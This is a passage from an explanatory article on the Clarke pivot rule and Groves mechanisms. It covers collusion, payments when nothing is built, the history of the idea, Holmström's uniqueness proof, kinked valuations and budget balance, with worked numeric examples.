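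Sinn's condition seems reasonable for street lighting or defence, but it fails for a good that matters to only a few people. If ten households get all the benefit of a sea wall and the whole town shares the cost equally, the relative spread of valuations grows with the square root of the population. By Sinn's approximation, with an elasticity of one, the surplus stays between 5 and 6 per cent of the cost however large the town becomes.

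### When B and C collude

Clarke believed that side deals would not move the quantity of the public good away from its best level. He expected people to bargain only to recover the surplus, either by coordinating their reports or by renegotiating their assigned prices. Because the surplus was small, they would rarely find this worth the trouble.

But people can also collude to change the outcome. Suppose B and C both report −100. The total is −120, so the lane stays unpaved. Removing either report would leave the total at −20, still negative, so neither B nor C is pivotal and neither pays anything. B avoids a loss of 10 and C a loss of 40, but the group forgoes an efficient project.

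B and C don't need to pay each other for this, and neither can gain by breaking the agreement. But B takes a risk, because if C reports −40 after all, B alone has blocked the project and owes 40. Tideman and Tullock found that, for choices of quantity, each member's gain from a coalition rises with the square of its size minus one, and with the square of the gap between members' valuations and their shares. They suspected, but did not prove, that most voting methods were easier to distort, particularly because coalitions are hard to organise when a vote covers several issues at once.

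### Paying when nothing is built

Now suppose the lane is worth only 20 to C. The three valuations add up to 290, which is less than the cost, so the neighbours should not build. C's net value is −80, the total is −10, and the project fails. Without C's report the total would be +70, so C is pivotal. C therefore pays 70 to keep the lane as it was, which is better for C than losing 80 if the project went ahead.

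More than one person can be pivotal. Apt (2011), in *A Primer on Strategic Games*, gives the example of a project that costs 30, split equally among three people who value it at 4, 3 and 22. They don't build it, and the first two pay taxes of 5 and 6.

In *A Solution to the Public Good Provision Problem*, Fryxell argues that "if nothing is produced, no one should pay", and shows that Clarke's mechanism violates this principle. Fryxell proposes replacing it with a "cost-sharing pivotal mechanism", which extends the pivot rule to choices that are costly to carry out. For large populations and governments with the power to tax, Fryxell says, the new mechanism meets the principle while remaining truthful and efficient.

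Apt notes that every truthful mechanism for such projects has this defect if it is feasible, meaning that it never needs outside money. The original neighbours show why the defect is hard to avoid. Suppose each of them pays nothing if the lane stays unpaved, and otherwise pays whatever part of the 300 the others' valuations do not cover. Honesty is still a dominant strategy. A pays 150, B 60 and C 30, and each gains 30, but the payments fall 60 short of the cost. Fryxell's budget balances only as the population grows large, so that result need not conflict with the one Apt notes.

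### How economists received the idea

Clarke's thesis adviser was George Stigler, a leading Chicago economist. According to a tribute published by the Cato Institute, Stigler did not believe that Clarke had solved the problem and refused to give him a doctorate for it. Clarke had a young family and could not afford to start another thesis, so he left without the degree and went to work in Washington. (The tribute is less reliable on the scheme itself, since it says that people pay what they bid.)

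Tideman (2013) reports in *Tullock, Tideman, and the Origins of the Demand-Revealing Process* that Gordon Tullock, the editor of *Public Choice*, did not understand the paper when he accepted it but thought it was important if it was right. The paper made little impression at first, which Tideman and Tullock later attributed partly to an idea that ran against most economists' intuition and partly to Clarke's "difficult writing style". In their 1976 article, they began with a choice between two options, which is much easier to follow than demand schedules, and said that the demand-revealing process solved problems "previously thought to be unsolvable".

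According to the Cato Institute, as economists came to recognise Clarke's work, some warned Stigler that it would look bad if Clarke won a Nobel prize for an idea Stigler had rejected as a thesis. Chicago awarded Clarke his doctorate in 1978. By then he had little chance of a post at a leading university, and he spent most of his career analysing federal regulations at the Office of Management and Budget.

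## Groves 1973 and Holmström 1979: the general payment rule and its uniqueness

Theodore Groves came to the problem through the economics of planning. Lerner and other advocates of market socialism wanted state managers to follow the planners' rules, but the planners relied on those managers for information. In *Incentives in Teams* (1973), Groves pointed out that every large organisation has this difficulty and looked for a way to pay managers that would make them tell head office the truth.

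### Managers who may lie to head office

The organisation is a conglomerate whose divisions interact only through head office. Each manager observes conditions in one division, exchanges messages with head office and runs the division. Head office makes a decision that affects every division, such as how to share out a scarce material. It wants to maximise total profit, but each division keeps its own profit, so a manager may gain by sending false information.

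Groves first considered two familiar pay schemes. In the first, head office pays a wage to managers who make the right decisions and dismisses the rest, but it depends on the managers for the information it needs to judge which decisions are right. In the second, every manager gets a share of total profit. This requires less information, but head office must be able to observe the total, and one manager's bad decision reduces all the others' pay.

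His own scheme lets each manager keep the division's profit and adds a payment from head office:

C_i = (expected profit of the rest of the organisation) − A_i.

Head office calculates the expected profit from the messages it receives, assuming that they are true and that everyone makes the best decisions based on them. A_i is a constant, which Groves compared to the price of a franchise.

Suppose head office has one spare machine, which would earn 10 in division X and 7 in division Y. If X gets it, X keeps the 10. If Y gets it, head office pays X the 7 that Y is expected to earn. X also pays a fee, which is the same either way, so X wants the machine only if it would earn more with it than the 7 Y could.

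Groves also described the payments as prices for the resources that head office hands out. These prices generally differ between divisions, as when a monopolist sets a separate price for each customer. In his main example, where output is a quadratic function of inputs, identical divisions face the same price rule, which includes a quantity discount.

### What Groves proved, and what came later

Groves's theorem concerns a Nash equilibrium. If all the other managers send honest messages and make the best decisions, a manager's expected pay equals the organisation's expected profit minus a constant, so the manager does best by doing what is best for the organisation. Groves assumed that the best strategy is unique and that conditions in one division reveal nothing about conditions in another. He did not show that honesty is best whatever the other managers do.

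Groves presented an early version of his 1973 article at a congress of the Econometric Society in Cambridge, England, in September 1970, the year before Clarke's article appeared. The published article cites neither Clarke nor Vickrey. Tideman and Plassmann find the same principle in Groves's 1970 dissertation, where every member of a team receives the entire benefit of the team's joint output.

Groves and Loeb (1974) proved the dominant-strategy result in *Incentives and Public Inputs*, a discussion paper that became a journal article in 1975. They considered firms that share an input. A central agency sets the quantity of the input after each firm has reported its revenue at every quantity. Holmström (1979), in *Groves' Scheme on Restricted Domains*, credits them with the first proof that honesty is a dominant strategy under Groves's scheme when people can report their valuations in full.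 He adds that Clarke had already proved this for valuations that vary along a single dimension. According to Tideman and Plassmann, Groves and Loeb did not know Clarke's work.

Their result is called a Nash equilibrium in *Incentive Games with Incomplete Information*, a paper by d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet for a 1975 colloquium. But the paper notes that honesty must be an equilibrium for every revenue function the other firms might have. Since any report the others can make could also be true, this makes honesty a dominant strategy.

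The constant A_i also changed. Clarke's fixed charge and the second-highest bid in Vickrey's auction both depend on what the other people report, so neither rule fits the 1973 formula unless A_i can vary with those reports. Holmström credits Groves and Loeb with proving that any such term works, while Tideman and Plassmann attribute the general family to a paper that Groves published in 1976. Either way, the formula that economists now call a Groves mechanism is more general than the one in the 1973 article.

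### The general rule

Let w_j be the valuation that person j reports, and let x* be the outcome with the largest sum of reported valuations. A Groves mechanism chooses x* and gives person i the transfer

t_i = Σ w_j(x*) + h_i,

summing over everyone except i. The term h_i can be any function of the other people's reports, but i's own report must not affect it.

The proof that honesty is a dominant strategy is short. Person i's welfare is v_i(x*) + Σ w_j(x*) + h_i. Since i cannot change h_i, i wants the outcome that makes v_i(x) + Σ w_j(x) as large as possible. The mechanism picks the outcome that makes w_i(x) + Σ w_j(x) as large as possible. If i reports w_i = v_i, the two sums are the same, so the mechanism picks the outcome i wants. This is true whatever the others report.

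The pivot rule is the case where h_i is the negative of the largest total value the others could have had without i. In the paved lane example, A, B and C have net values of +80, −10 and −40. B and C together value building at −50 and could have had 0 without A, so A's transfer is −50 − 0 = −50. B and C are not pivotal, so the two terms cancel and their transfers are zero.

The same choice of h_i gives the second-price auction. When A wins the parking space, B and C get nothing from the outcome, but without A the space would have been worth 90 to B. A's transfer is therefore 0 − 90.

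With h_i = 0, each neighbour receives the sum of the others' values. A pays 50, B receives 40 and C receives 70, so the organiser pays out 60 overall. A ends up with 80 − 50 = 30, B with −10 + 40 = 30, and C with −40 + 70 = 30. Each neighbour's net gain equals the whole surplus of 30, so none of them wants to reduce it.

A fixed fee of 20 each, like Groves's franchise price, would recover the 60. But the organiser has to set the fee before seeing the reports. If the lane turned out to be worth only 20 to C, the neighbours would not build it, nobody would receive anything, and the organiser would be left with 60 in fees. This was not a problem for Groves, because he regarded the payments as "success indicators" that need not add up to any particular sum.

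### Why gaps between valuations matter

Vickrey looked for cheaper truthful payments and found none, but he did not prove that none existed. In 1977 Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont proved that every efficient, truthful mechanism is a Groves mechanism if people might have any valuations, or any continuous ones. The payments must then deter many possible lies, so an organiser who could rule some valuations out beforehand might have more freedom in choosing payments. Mark Walker showed in 1978 that the result still holds if valuations are concave, which roughly means that each further unit is worth no more than the one before.

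The result fails on some small domains. Suppose an object is worth either 0 or 10 to a bidder, and 5 to the only rival. Under the second-price rule, the bidder wins when it is worth 10 and pays 5. Charging 7 instead would also make honesty optimal. A bidder with a value of 10 gains 3 by being honest and nothing by reporting 0, while a bidder with a value of 0 would lose 7 by reporting 10. This is not a Groves mechanism, because h_i varies with the bidder's own report: it is −7 for a report of 10 and −5 for a report of 0.

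Now suppose that every value from 0 to 10 is possible. Efficiency requires a bidder with a value of 6 to win. At a price of 7, winning would leave that bidder 1 worse off, so the bidder would report 4 to avoid it. A price below 5 also fails, because at a price of 3, for example, a bidder with a value of 4 would report 6 to win. The price must therefore be 5.

The lecture notes *Uniqueness of the VCG Mechanism* give a similar example, in which the winner could pay the second-highest price plus a fixed amount, such as 1/3 or 1/4. Sellers can profit from such gaps. In the two-value case, the price could be as high as 10, twice the revenue from the second-price rule. *Revenue-Optimal Efficient Mechanism Design* (2025) derives the efficient mechanism that raises the most revenue when the domain falls into separate pieces. This mechanism belongs to a wider family than Groves's.

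### Holmström's proof

Holmström showed that uniqueness depends on whether the domain has gaps, not on how large it is. He called a domain smoothly connected if any valuation in it can be changed gradually into any other without leaving the domain. A parameter y runs from 0 to 1 along the path between the two valuations. Conditions (i) and (ii) require the path to start at one valuation and end at the other. Condition (iii) requires the value of each outcome to be differentiable in y. Condition (iv) requires a single number K to bound these derivatives for all outcomes that the efficient rule selects somewhere along the path.

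To see why this is enough, hold the other people's reports fixed. Any transfer at all can be written as the others' reported value of the outcome plus a remainder g, and the proof has to show that g does not depend on one's own report. Let F(m, y) be the group's total when a person's true valuation is y and they report m. Then:

- F(m, y) is largest at m = y, because the mechanism is efficient.
- F(m, y) + g(m) is also largest at m = y, because this sum is the person's own welfare and the mechanism is truthful.

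Call the two maximum values P(y) and Q(y), so that g(y) = Q(y) − P(y). Neither maximum can change faster than K, so g cannot change faster than 2K. When y increases slightly, each maximum changes, to a first approximation, only because the value of the chosen outcome to the person changes. Adjusting the report adds nothing, since it was already the best one. The chosen outcome is the same in both cases, so P and Q have the same slope and the slope of g is zero. Holmström proves this for almost every point on the path. Since g's rate of change is limited, this is enough to show that g is the same at both ends.

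In the auction, a price of 7 would make the bidder's welfare drop from 0 to −2 as their value rose past 5. A bidder whose value was just above 5 could avoid the drop by reporting a value just below 5.

Holmström then showed that every convex domain is smoothly connected. The path between any two valuations in the domain is a weighted average of them, with the weight moving from one to the other. The result covers the set of all continuous valuations, the set of all concave ones, and the much smaller set of concave quadratic ones, so the theorems of Green and Laffont and of Walker follow as special cases. It also covers the neighbours, if the lane's value to each of them can be any number in some range.

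### Kinks and condition (iv)

A domain can have no gaps and still allow payments other than Groves's. Suppose neighbours are placing a lamp along a lane. A loses 1 for every metre between the lamp and A's gate, and nobody else cares where it goes, so the efficient rule puts the lamp wherever A reports the gate to be. Suppose A also receives an extra 0.50 for every metre up the lane that A reports. Exaggerating by a metre would gain A 0.50 but lose A 1, so A still does best to be honest, even though the extra payment depends on A's report. This is possible because A's valuation has a sharp peak where the efficient rule puts the lamp, so condition (iii) fails there. Holmström gave a counterexample of the same kind.

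Carbajal (2010), in *On the uniqueness of Groves mechanisms and the payoff equivalence principle*, identified which kinks break uniqueness. His condition, which is necessary and sufficient under some regularity assumptions, restricts the slopes on either side of a kink. A lamp at 40 metres becomes more valuable to A as the gate's position approaches 40 and less valuable once the gate is past it, so the slope falls from +1 to −1. Peaks like this one break uniqueness, but valley-shaped kinks do not. Carbajal and Ely (2012), in *Mechanism Design Without Revenue Equivalence*, showed that where valuations are neither convex nor smooth, the rule for choosing outcomes still limits people's payoffs to a range.

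In *The uniqueness of dynamic Groves mechanisms on restricted domains*, Yoon (2020) extended Carbajal's condition to groups that make a decision in every period while their members' private information changes. In *Strategy-proof characterizations of the pivotal mechanisms on restricted domains*, Nakamura (2019) identified the restricted domains on which Hervé Moulin's 1986 characterisations of the pivot rule still hold.

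Holmström left one question open. He thought condition (iv), the limit on rates of change, might well follow from the other three. The later theorems do not settle this, and Yoon simply assumes a limit of the same kind. But a short example shows that the answer is no. Let outcomes x and valuations y both run from 0 to 1, let the other people be indifferent, and let

v(x; y) = −(y − x)²/x² for x > 0, and v(0; y) = −y².

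The efficient outcome is always x = y, which is worth 0. For each x the valuation changes smoothly with y, so the first three conditions hold. But its slope, 2(x − y)/x², grows without limit as x approaches 0, so condition (iv) fails.

Without condition (iv), uniqueness can fail. Suppose a mechanism charges half a unit to anyone who reports y = 0 and nothing to anyone else. A person whose true valuation is y = 0 could avoid the charge by reporting a higher value, but would then get an outcome worth −1. Nobody else has a reason to lie. This is not a Groves mechanism, because the charge depends on the person's own report. Holmström's theorem therefore needs condition (iv) or something in its place.

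### The budget

Holmström's main result, which he described as "a negative one", was that restricting preferences to a narrower convex domain allows no mechanisms beyond those of Groves. Economists already knew that the transfers in a Groves mechanism need not sum to zero, and they had some reason to hope that narrower assumptions about preferences would allow better mechanisms.

To see why Groves mechanisms may fail to balance the budget, suppose only A and B share the lane and each has a net value between −10 and +10. A receives B's reported value plus h_A, and B receives A's plus h_B. The budget balances only if h_A + h_B = −T, where T is the total value of the efficient outcome. T is 20 if both report +10 and 0 if either reports −10.

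The sum of h_A + h_B over the two cases in which the neighbours agree must equal the sum over the two in which they disagree. Since h_A depends only on B's report and h_B only on A's, both sums contain the same four numbers. But budget balance requires the first sum to be −20 and the second to be 0, so no choice of h_A and h_B can balance the budget in all four cases.

Some problems do allow balance. In the lighting example, suppose the organiser knows that each neighbour's demand falls by 1 with every hour, and has to learn only the starting points a, b and c, which were 24, 15 and 9. As long as the neighbours want some light, T is (a + b + c − 30)²/6. Its expansion contains squares and products of two starting points, but no term that involves all three, so each term can go into the h of a neighbour whose starting point it does not contain. Under one such choice, A pays 13 and C pays 5.50,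 on top of their shares of the cost, and B receives the 18.50. The paved lane example has no formula for T that can be divided this way.

Apt and Estévez-Fernández (2008), in *Sequential pivotal mechanisms for public project problems*, note that several natural problems have no balanced Groves mechanism. They found that when people report one after another, some strategies are still optimal for each person but reduce the money the group loses. Guo, Markakis and colleagues (2013) cite Holmström's theorem to explain why, in many settings, only Groves mechanisms are both efficient and truthful.

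d’Aspremont and Gérard-Varet got round the problem by asking for less. They took the model of Groves and Loeb and supposed that each firm has beliefs about how likely the others' possible revenue functions are. Honesty then has to be best only on average, given those beliefs, and only if the others are honest too. The term h_i may now depend on one's own report as long as its expected value does not, and this leaves enough freedom to balance the budget in every case.

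Suppose A and B each think the other's net value is equally likely to be anywhere between −10 and +10. A pays B a²/40 and B pays A b²/40, where a and b are their reports, so the transfers always sum to zero. If A raises a by a small amount d, the chance of building rises by d/20, which is worth vd/20 to A, where v is A's true net value. A's payment rises by about ad/20. These two amounts are equal when a = v, so A does best to report v.

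This depends on A being unsure what B will report. If A's net value is 8, an honest report costs A 1.60. But if A knows that B will report +10, A can report 0, pay nothing, and still get the lane. The organiser also has to know what people believe in order to set the payments, and not all of d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet's results hold when people might misreport their beliefs as well. Holmström notes that, if people's valuations are independent, any payments that induce truthful reports in this weaker sense must equal those of a Groves mechanism in expectation.
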